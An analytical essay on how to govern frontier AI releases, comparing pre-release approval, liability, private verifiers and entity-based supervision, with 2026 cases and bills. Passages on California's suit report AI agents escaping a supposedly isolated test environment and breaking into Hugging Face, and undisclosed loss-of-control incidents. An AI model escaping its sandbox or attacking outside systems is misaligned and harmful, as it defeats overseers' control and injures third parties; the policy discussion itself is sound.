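A regulator has most influence over a company that still needs something from it. Before launch, the company wants to start selling, so it has a reason to answer questions quickly and fix what the reviewer finds. Once the model is on sale, other businesses build products on it, and withdrawing it hurts them as well as the developer. The regulator may then hesitate to act, or do a lot of damage when it does, as the 19-day disappearance of Fable 5 suggested. *Certified Safe* recommends that any regime for frontier AI consider making some steps conditional on approval, because this encourages companies to be open and to comply.

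Governments also know things that private testers can't. An intelligence agency may have learned that a hostile group is trying to make a particular toxin, or that foreign hackers are looking for a way into a certain type of industrial controller. A private laboratory might rate a model's ability as harmless because it doesn't know that anyone is seeking it. Sexton therefore wants the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security consulted before a model is cleared, and warns that private auditors would find classified material harder to obtain than a government agency would.

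This last argument supports government involvement but doesn't settle who should decide. Officials could brief cleared testers inside the companies, or run one secret test and pass on the result. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Sexton's demand that evaluations be as transparent as practicable, since the public can't check a refusal based on secret intelligence.

### When safety rules work better than lawsuits

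In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School identified four considerations for deciding whether the state should impose safety rules or leave injurers to pay damages: whether private parties or the authority know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that lawsuits are appropriate for the typical accident, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

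His companion paper sets out the mechanism. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, imagines a firm that spends an amount *x* on care. More care lowers *p(x)*, the probability of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

A firm that worries only about lawsuits minimises something smaller:

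*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × (the lesser of *h* and *y*)

Here *q* is the probability that someone sues after an accident, and *y* is the value of the firm's assets, which is the most it can lose. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the developer has assets of $100 billion, and there is an even chance of a suit. Even a rational, well-informed developer will then take far too little care, because it will act as if the harm were $50 billion, a tenth of the real figure.

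A frontier developer is a rich company and can usually pay for everyday harms. But Shavell observed that even a large firm's capacity for harm often exceeds its assets, and the damage from a pandemic or a long failure of the power grid would exceed anyone's assets. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which takes nuclear power as its model, points out that a company can't pay more than it has, whatever the law provides. It proposes that developers alone should be liable for AI catastrophes, without proof of fault but up to a cap, so that insurers can offer cover.

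Insurance could restore part of the incentive to be careful. Shavell (2008) argues in *Liability for Accidents* that an insurer that can observe how careful a firm is will charge a careless one more. But to set such a premium, an insurer would have to examine a frontier model, preferably before release, which would amount to pre-release assessment by a private company. Insurers may not want the business either, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) notes that they are excluding more AI-related losses from their policies as those losses mount.

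Some victims may never sue the developer whose model harmed them. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice knows which chatbot gave it, but a hospital whose computers fail in a cyberattack may never learn which model wrote the malicious code. If it does find out, the developer can blame the criminal who misused the product. In theory, a court can make up for missed suits by raising damages. If only half of injurers ever face a claim, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. But this doesn't work when the company couldn't pay even the original damages, so in a catastrophe courts can't make up for missed suits this way.

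**Who knows more about the risk?** The developer knows its own model best, which favours lawsuits. In Shavell's model, a regulator who can't tell firms apart has to set one standard that suits the average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. This is less of a problem with frontier AI, because there are few developers and a reviewer can examine each model individually. Shavell also considers a case where the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms don't. A government with classified intelligence could be in that position. If developers underestimate the danger because they lack this information, they take even less care under liability alone, which strengthens the case for a safety rule.

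Courts applying the usual negligence rule need knowledge too, because they have to decide how much care was enough, and nobody has a settled answer for a frontier model. Shavell adds that the rule covers how carefully a firm acts but does little to limit how much of an activity it undertakes, and gives research and development as an example. A developer could follow every accepted precaution and still build dangerous systems faster than society would choose.

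Relying on lawsuits costs nothing until harm occurs, whereas reviewing products before release means paying reviewers every year. But Shavell cites estimates that administering lawsuits takes a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Advance review would be far too expensive for millions of ordinary apps. For a few frontier models a year, the reviewers' salaries would be small beside the cost of training the models, which *Certified Safe* already put at more than $100 million each in 2024. Delay would be a bigger drawback than the salaries.

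The four considerations therefore favour lawsuits for some harms and safety rules for others. For bad advice or a defamatory answer, the victim is easy to find and the company can pay, so lawsuits are the better tool. For a catastrophe, the company's limited assets and the difficulty of suing are strong reasons for safety rules, though the developer's better knowledge still favours lawsuits. In Shavell's model, it is generally best to use both, unless liability provides so little incentive that it adds nothing to the rule. *Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper that proposes its own liability framework for AI, also concedes that lawsuits come too late to prevent some harms and must be combined with regulation.

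This reasoning has two limits. First, Shavell compares lawsuits with safety rules in general, and a state can enforce those rules by inspection without approving each product. The case for checking every release depends on irreversible harm and on the regulator's bargaining power. Second, the weakness of lawsuits can also be an argument for private governance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes that argument, finding liability poorly suited to governing frontier development.

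### A break-even test

A simple calculation can show when review is worth its price. It pays if:

chance that the model is dangerous × chance that review catches it × harm avoided > cost of delay + expected cost of false blocks

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one frontier model in 100 is dangerous enough to cause $100 billion of harm, and review catches half of the dangerous ones. The expected benefit of reviewing a model is then 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million. Suppose review also takes 30 days and each day of delay costs society $10 million, for a total of $300 million. If two reviews in 100 wrongly block a model, at a cost of $5 billion each time, that adds an expected $100 million per review. Review is then narrowly worthwhile, with an expected benefit of $500 million against a cost of $400 million.

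The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input (starting value) | Lower value | Net result | Higher value | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous (1%) | 0.1% | −$350 million | 10% | +$4.6 billion |
| Harm avoided ($100 billion) | $10 billion | −$350 million | $1 trillion | +$4.6 billion |
| Chance that review catches the danger (50%) | 10% | −$300 million | 100% | +$600 million |
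| Length of review (30 days) | 10 days | +$300 million | 90 days | −$500 million |
| Reviews ending in a false block (2%) | 0.5% | +$175 million | 8% | −$200 million |

The answer depends mainly on the chance that a model is dangerous and the size of the harm it would cause. Informed people disagree about each by a factor of ten or more, and the calculation multiplies the two. At the starting values, review breaks even when one model in 125 is dangerous. If the harm were $1 trillion, the break-even rate would be one in 1,250, and if it were $10 billion, about one in 12. Two people can therefore agree about how competent the reviewers are and still disagree about whether to have them.

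Better tests can add only limited benefit, because a review can't catch more than 100 per cent of dangerous models. But with the other starting values unchanged, a review that catches fewer than 40 per cent costs more than it saves.

Of these factors, legislators have the most control over the delay. In this example, a 90-day review, the limit reported in drafts of the June executive order, would break even if one model in 50 were dangerous. Releasing the model early to people who defend hospitals and power grids, as Sexton recommends, would reduce the losses from waiting and might also prevent some harm. A quick first screening that cleared obviously weaker models within days would reduce those losses too. The rule that decides which models need review also matters. If a threshold based on computing power covers dozens of harmless models, the average chance that a reviewed model is dangerous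 falls, and review may no longer be worth the wait.

"Harm avoided" is also easy to overestimate. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model three months later, a block mostly postpones the harm. If a company can withdraw a hosted model at the first sign of misuse, review prevents only the harm done before the withdrawal. Review is therefore worth more for downloadable weights than for hosted models of the same ability. The calculation also omits the benefit that developers who expect a review may build safer models, in which case review could be worthwhile even if it never blocked one.

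### Two early designs

The detailed designs for assessment predate the events of 2026. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply, such as licensing.

Under the paper's draft standards, a developer would assess a model for dangerous abilities and for whether people could control it, and outside experts would examine it as well. Depending on the assessed risk, rules agreed beforehand would then allow unrestricted release, require extra safeguards or prohibit release. If someone discovered a new ability after launch, the developer would repeat the assessment. The paper also suggested that developers avoid large jumps in ability from one model to the next, so that reviewers would have a better idea of what to expect.

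*Certified Safe* went further a year later and proposed a procedure based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The procedure would begin before training and apply to any model that a company planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power.

1. The company applies for permission to train. It describes the model, estimates how its abilities will grow during training, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
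2. While the regulator monitors the training, it lists the requirements that the finished model must meet. The company proposes an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the company may release it and what monitoring and security it must maintain afterwards.

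Assessment starts early to guard against theft. Someone who steals a model's weights gets almost everything the developer paid to create, and a thief can take them as soon as training ends, so a check at release comes too late. Starting early would also let the regulator see internal use, although *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the most likely ways for a company to evade the rules.

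In 2024, the government could not yet run the regime the report proposed. According to the report, nobody had a complete list of requirements that would prove a model ready for release, or reliable experiments to test each of them. The report's most urgent recommendations were to improve testing, start defining what "ready" means and get better at tracking the use of computing power.

### Rules in law instead of improvised control

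Sexton, who relies less on predictions of catastrophe, writes that by August 2026 the White House already decided which models came out, so Congress was choosing between control under published rules and control without them. He says the Fable 5 directive wasn't based on a systematic comparison with other models, and that the officials who heard about the jailbreak hadn't taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. He asks whether the same officials would have acted against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, after a similar call. Customers can't rely on a clearance that may depend on how well a company gets on with the president.

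He wants a system that covers every developer releasing frontier models in the United States and assesses whether each model is safe to release. Decisions to block or release a model would be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Oversight would continue after launch, and the burden should be light enough not to deter smaller competitors. He thinks either CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the work, but CAISI would need much more funding in both cases.

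This is a good argument for people who dislike state control, because they can accept it and still prefer a free market to a regulator. They only have to prefer a regulator with deadlines and published reasons to a letter on a Friday afternoon. The argument is somewhat weaker if de facto approval really ended in July, but the public record since then is too thin to show whether it did.

The memo leaves two problems. First, a law that bars the release of any model that fails review gives a standing veto to whoever conducts the review, although Sexton says the aim is not to give the government one. He accepts that if the executive branch directly held this power, this or a later administration could use it for purposes other than safety. Second, none of the features he lists would stop the Commerce Department from using its existing powers to send another export-control letter after a model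 had passed review. Unless Congress expressly limited those powers, companies would face both the formal procedure and the improvised one.

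## The case against, from those who doubt the state

Many opponents of an approval regime accept that frontier models carry serious risks but object to letting officials decide which models are released. Some doubt that officials are competent to judge. Others expect officials to protect friendly companies or punish hostile ones. Congress can address doubts about competence by funding better testers and more computing power. But funding won't make officials more honest, and a well-staffed agency that serves a company or a president can do more damage than a weak one. Other critics argue that even a competent and honest reviewer would achieve little, because developers abroad could ignore it.

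### What officials can know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody can gather the facts needed to plan an economy, because they are scattered among millions of people who know their own work and surroundings. Prices let these people adjust to one another without a central office. A general-purpose model raises the same difficulty, since officials can't list in advance what nurses, programmers and fraudsters will do with it. The technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer concluded in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

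Lyons (2026) applies a similar argument to frontier models in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't know what might happen. Researchers can measure a drug's dangers because its chemical make-up is fixed, but a language model receives an almost endless range of requests, and even its developers can't predict or eliminate its hallucinations, the false statements it presents as fact. He concludes that a government certificate could reduce some risks but would give a false sense of security.

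A reviewer doesn't have to foresee every use, however. If testers ask a model to break into a well-defended network and it succeeds, they know it has that ability, whatever else people might do with it. If it fails, they learn much less, because someone else may find a better way of asking. Lyons's argument is therefore a good one against certifying models as safe, but a weaker one against blocking a model that testers have found to be dangerous. He also praises Anthropic for discovering Mythos's hacking ability in its own tests and holding the model back, which he takes as evidence that companies know their models best. It is equally evidence that tests before release can reveal a danger, and outsiders with the same access could run them too.

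Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt estimates of the odds of catastrophe. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that forecasts of AI catastrophe are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Forecasters have no past cases to work from, as insurers do with car accidents, and no fixed rules from which to calculate the odds, as poker players do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a break-even calculation can show what a decision depends on but can't settle it. They would then favor freedom, because they think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people based on controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. A supporter of assessment can reply that the potential victims of a pathogen never agreed to the risk, so leaving the developer free also imposes one side's contested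 beliefs on everybody else.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

Even a well-informed official may have bad incentives. Milton and Rose Friedman described the problem in *Free to Choose* (1980), using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their example. An official who approves a drug that kills people will be on the front page, while one who delays a drug that would have saved just as many will probably hear no complaint, because the patients who die never knew the drug could have helped them. It is therefore safer for the official to delay, even when more people die as a result. *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), a Washington Examiner editorial, opposes approval for AI models by comparing it to the FDA's insistence on approval, which it argues has held back promising medicines.

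The people who lose when an AI model is blocked are easier to hear. The customers and security experts who objected when Fable 5 disappeared knew what they had lost, and OpenAI complained publicly about its own delay. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, so they evidently did not feel safe leaving them in place.

But this pressure protects famous companies' finished models. Nobody will petition for a model that a start-up decided not to build because it couldn't afford the wait. Developers may also make a model less useful to be sure of passing. The filter that Anthropic added before Fable's return blocked harmless coding work more often, a small loss to each of many users, who had little reason to organise. A fixed deadline would help with delay, since an official who wanted to hold a model back would have to act and give reasons. It would not help with the models and features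 that developers gave up before applying.

### Rules that suit the biggest companies

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation themselves, because the state can keep out new competitors and hamper substitute products. The paper changed how economists saw regulation, which they had often assumed was meant to protect the public. Established firms lobby for such rules because each gains a lot from them, while each customer loses too little to have a reason to study the subject and lobby against them. In one test, Stigler found that the weight limits American states set for lorries in the 1930s partly reflected the strength of the interests involved, including railways that competed with lorries and farmers who used them.

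Lyons writes that economists were less surprised than most people when Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. He doesn't doubt that Altman worries about safety, but points out that OpenAI can absorb compliance costs much more easily than a start-up. Licensing can also make competitors' products more alike, because they all have to meet the same requirements.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By March 2026 he was saying the company wanted a "permissioning regime" for chips and models. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, he also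 conceded that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors.

Sacks also objected when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him as saying that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thought the plan would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. Some people on the left have a related worry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

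Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei noted that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although he accepts that big chains probably find compliance easier.

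An exemption answers Sacks's complaint about small custom models, as long as legislators keep it in the law. It helps less with a newcomer about to cross the threshold, the kind of company incumbents have most reason to fear. That company would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. Exemptions also reduce safety. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislators who want to avoid helping incumbents therefore have to leave some of those models unchecked or pay for the checks from public funds.

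### A veto as a political weapon

An official with a veto could use it to punish a company for something unrelated to its model. Londoño, of the Cato Institute, says the FDA has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and expects an AI regulator to treat disfavoured companies the same way. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, asks readers to imagine Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the government could have held up everything the company sold. Anthropic could afford to lose some military business over its refusal to support certain uses, but it might have given in if its next public model had been at stake.

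The same power could affect what models say. Castro sees AI models as closer to publishing than to medicine, and notes that the United States has long rejected government approval of speech before publication. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how the conditions might change. One administration might ask a developer to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The developer could challenge that demand under the First Amendment, but it would lose sales during the case, so it might quietly change the model's answers instead.

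More funding would not prevent political bias. Thorough testers will find faults in every frontier model, so a politically directed agency could ignore the faults in one company's product and act on similar faults in another's. A larger staff would find more faults for it to choose from.

Supporters of a vetting law answer that the alternative is worse, and Londoño partly agrees. He considers FDA-style approval "deeply flawed", but prefers it to the White House's unwritten control of releases in 2026. He argues that a law would require officials to base decisions on specific technical risks, and that Congress would define and oversee their powers. His own example of political reviews at the FDA shows that these protections can fail, so he can claim only that a law would be safer than unwritten control. He wants Congress to write a narrow statute covering only significant risks. The Center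 for American Progress also wants Congress to constrain the executive by law, citing Trump's record of retaliation against enemies and arguing that no president should have sole control over the industry.

### How China's filing requirement became an approval

Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, uses China to show how a modest check can grow. In his account, China began with a light registration requirement that applied after launch. Regulators then withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and conformed with "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing.

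The early rules fit this account. From March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise society had to file details of them within ten working days of starting the service. Matt Sheehan, who traced the rules' history for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), explains that Chinese filing systems traditionally only give the government a record and are explicitly not licences. The generative AI rules issued in July 2023 required companies to meet the existing filing duties. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, began accepting filings only once it considered a model safe enough.

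That October, a Chinese standards body proposed numerical tests for models before filing. Less than 4 per cent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive questions, including those on ideology and politics, would have to be acceptable. The draft even covered what share of sensitive questions a model could refuse to answer.

Specialists have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Sheehan thinks it comes close in practice, but the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies merely register their security assessments with local offices. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to settle the question in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by reading the Chinese documents and interviewing lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. The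 lawyers said that the original registration was still largely a formality, but that officials had added a second, much harder procedure alongside it for generative AI services open to the public.

Under the harder procedure, a company creates test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If they dislike its answers, the company retrains it and submits it again, sometimes for several rounds. A company can't formally fail, though the process may take a long time. By August 2024, 190 models had passed. The government publishes only the successful filings, so the total number of models submitted isn't public.

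Loesel is therefore right that Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market. But officials built a second, stricter procedure alongside the original registry rather than simply tightening the registry, and the published rules barely changed. "Practice started first," one lawyer told Bit Wise, "and then formal law-making may follow later." Gradual change like this is hard to resist because legislators and courts have no new text to examine.

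The Chinese case gives less support to Loesel's claim that safety rules turn into censorship. The 2022 rules singled out algorithms with influence over public opinion, and the agency that ran the registry was already a censor. China's controls on model output grew out of its existing controls on speech, while the American order of June 2026 started from a test of hacking ability. An American developer can also take the government to court, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation. The Chinese experience is a better warning about filing requirements that set no deadline for officials to respond. If a law treats a filing as accepted after a fixed number of days, officials can't turn the requirement to file into a requirement to get a licence by failing to reply.

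### Rivals and open models abroad

Sacks predicts that an AI regulator would create "long queues" and handicap the United States against China, which he thinks won't accept the same constraints. Castro makes a similar argument, writing that developers often produce new models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft.

The aircraft comparison exaggerates the likely delay. The June order set a limit of 30 days, and the actual delays in 2026 were shorter. A short wait postpones sales more than research, because the developer can work on its next model in the meantime unless the reviewer also restricts internal use. China, too, makes companies wait before they launch a public chatbot. Its officials look mainly at political content, so Chinese developers may still escape tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But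 the need for approval at home hasn't stopped them from becoming serious competitors.

Restrictions can still drive foreign customers away. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* report that the British government is assessing the damage it would suffer without access to the best American models. Officials began the assessment partly because of the June restrictions on Fable 5. A customer may not mind a 30-day review it can plan for, but a sudden cut-off gives it a reason to find another supplier.

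Even if a national check caused no delay, open-weight models would limit what it could do. Castro compares this to attempts to restrict encryption, where rules on mainstream American companies would have done little to stop determined criminals from finding the same tools elsewhere. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that openly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, concludes that a government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to impose ever stricter controls, eventually on open models and possibly on researchers' movements.

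A few months can still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare, and they regard it as a fairly mild intervention if the government does it well. Software companies can fix many flaws in a few months, but a country can do much less in that time to protect itself against a new pathogen. A check on American models therefore protects more against hacking than against biological attack, and it does very little against either if nobody uses the time.

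### Lawsuits, rules on uses and resilience

Lyons would leave the first decision to developers and rely on lawsuits to keep them careful. He expects each case to show which abilities, settings and design choices cause real injuries, and industry standards to emerge from the results. He admits this would be slower and messier than licensing, but thinks it would adapt better to new technology. Castro would give CAISI more money to evaluate models and develop safeguards against specific dangers, but would not give it a veto. This is a consistent position for someone who thinks government testers can be competent but doesn't trust politicians with the power to stop a release.

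Governments could regulate the use of a model instead of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor want control to be as close to the user as possible, with the businesses and people who deploy AI. They warn that even these rules can be crude. If a law labels all AI in hiring "high-risk", it covers both a program that rejects applicants and one that merely turns scanned CVs into text.

They mainly propose building resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, they would pay outside experts to find flaws and use AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. For biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic biology products more carefully and track dangerous materials. These defences work whether an attacker used an American model, a foreign one or a textbook. A licensing system concentrates protection at a single point, and the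 theft of one model's weights can defeat it. Licensing could also leave many products dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, so that one attack could affect them all, as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that changes the economy gradually because organisations take time to adopt it. They don't rely on slow adoption to limit misuse, since an attacker needn't wait for others to adopt it. They accept that if AI became a superintelligence that might escape human control, limiting who has it would look appealing and perhaps necessary. Some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open models, could then make matters worse. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects their premise but suggests that their policy conclusions may still be correct, because a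 country facing stronger attacks can't risk slowing down its defences.

Resilience also requires a lot from the state. Kapoor and Narayanan say that Congress would have to fund it, agencies would have to work together, and someone would have to run warning systems and get help to thousands of local bodies. They admit that the federal government isn't known for doing such things well. Testing a handful of models a year would be a much smaller job, so people who oppose approval because they think officials are incompetent should expect resilience programmes to disappoint too. Those who mainly fear abuse of power have a better reason to prefer resilience, because an official who runs a hospital's cyber defences gains no control over what AI companies publish.

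### The first suits and the federal inquiry

State and federal officials repeatedly used existing law against AI companies in 2026, without needing new AI legislation. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the state's claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

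California's suit of 16 November is a more revealing test, because it concerns a model's behaviour before release. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that the company's practices are a public nuisance, the legal term for interference with rights shared by a community. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

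A government check at release would have come too late to prevent this attack, because the agents were still being tested when it happened. Existing law applied to OpenAI's conduct anyway. The investigation also produced information, as Lyons would expect. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

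California sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in between. Before the suit, the company had also paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring, Kahn reported in August. Fear of lawsuits may have encouraged these changes, but so may embarrassment or the risk of losing customers.

The penalties could be trivial or very large. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state also wants a court to make the company give up profits from the alleged practices and to order changes, which may matter more than the fines. Hugging Face said that the intruders had reached five customer datasets, so a company and its regulators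 could learn from this accident. Shavell's conditions imply that lawsuits would protect much less well against a harm too large for any developer to pay for.

Other state attorneys general have pressed OpenAI without going to court. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter arguing that the company may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission is relying on its power to investigate unfair or deceptive conduct, which includes misleading customers about a product.

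Anthropic has warned investors that it will probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its shares, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought this appeared to confirm the warning, although the agency said people at other AI companies had also received demands. Regulation after release can therefore raise the same suspicion of political motives as a veto, and an inquiry alone can cost a company money and frighten investors. But if a company resists a demand, the FTC needs a court's help to enforce it, and the company can keep selling its model during the dispute. With a veto, officials could stop the model first and leave the company to sue, as they did with Fable 5.

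## Proposals between free release and full approval

Some people think a few AI models are too dangerous to release unexamined but don't want an official to decide on every launch. They have proposed supervising companies instead of their products, having private auditors run the tests, or letting the government block a model only in an emergency. By December 2026, members of Congress had put most of these ideas into bills, although one of the bills would go further and require licensing.

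### Supervising the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers based on a characteristic of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, rather than the computing power used to train a particular model. A company above the chosen threshold would have to manage risk well across its whole business, including how it protects its model weights and supervises models that only its own staff use.

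Part of their argument is that thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations count only the computing power used in training, while newer "reasoning" models also gain ability from the computing power they use while answering. Two models trained with the same amount may therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Yearly spending is a cruder sign of danger, but a regulator can find it in a company's accounts, and start-ups and universities spend far less than any sensible threshold.

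Much of the danger also lies in what a company does, whether or not it is about to release anything. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a rule about release would not have applied. Bank supervisors already work in a comparable way. They check that a bank holds enough capital and that competent people decide who gets credit, but they don't approve each loan. An AI supervisor of this kind would not have to start a new review whenever a developer updated a model.

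The approach depends on the companies that spend the most being the first to build dangerous models. A small company that trains a capable model cheaply, perhaps on a larger model's outputs, would escape supervision and might publish the weights. A well-run company can also misjudge a model, and a supervisor who never looks at individual models would not learn of the mistake before the public did.

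Legislators have tended to combine the two approaches. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill places heavier duties on "large" and "very large" developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer's size depends on what it and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, so a company can't escape a duty by moving its research into a subsidiary.

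### Private auditors with a government licence

An independent verification organisation is a private auditor, licensed by government, that checks an AI developer's safety claims. Officials decide what verifiers must be able to do, license those that qualify and withdraw licences from those that do poor work. The developer opens its models and records to the verifier, and the government examines the verifier instead of the model. Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

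Supporters think private bodies can keep up with the technology better than an agency can. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argued that writing perfect rules and then freezing them would fail, and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. The design could also appeal to people who distrust the state, because a president who wanted to punish a developer would have to pressure several private firms with reputations to protect, rather than a single office.

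But in a competitive market for verification, a strict verifier may lose contracts to a lenient one if developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Credit-rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid them for the ratings. The small number of frontier developers worsens this conflict. An accountancy firm with 500 clients paying equal fees loses 0.2 per cent of its income when one leaves, while a verifier with five loses 20 per cent.

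A ban on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, like the one in Illinois, stops the crudest form of bribery, but an auditor on a flat fee still wants the developer to hire it again next year. A stronger rule would have the regulator assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. The developer could then no longer threaten to hire someone else, but the auditor would depend more on the government, which many supporters of private verification wanted to avoid.

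The government could also assess models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI blueprint that assumes a new industry of private assessors. It points out that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment "could be faster and more independent". Under the blueprint, developers would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. That removes one danger in Ball's version, where a lenient certificate would be worth more to a developer because it would also protect the company from lawsuits.

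### The Great American AI Act and the first FRONTIER Act

Private verifiers entered federal legislation with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in early June 2026. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office, the draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a basis in law and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The centre's AI security standards would have been voluntary.

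The draft resembled the California and New York laws but was broader in places. As FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident. The federal draft dropped this condition, so a long series of smaller cyberattacks could qualify. It also let a safety incident count as critical before anyone was harmed. But it covered only developers with revenue above $50 million.

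The draft's critics objected mainly to preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

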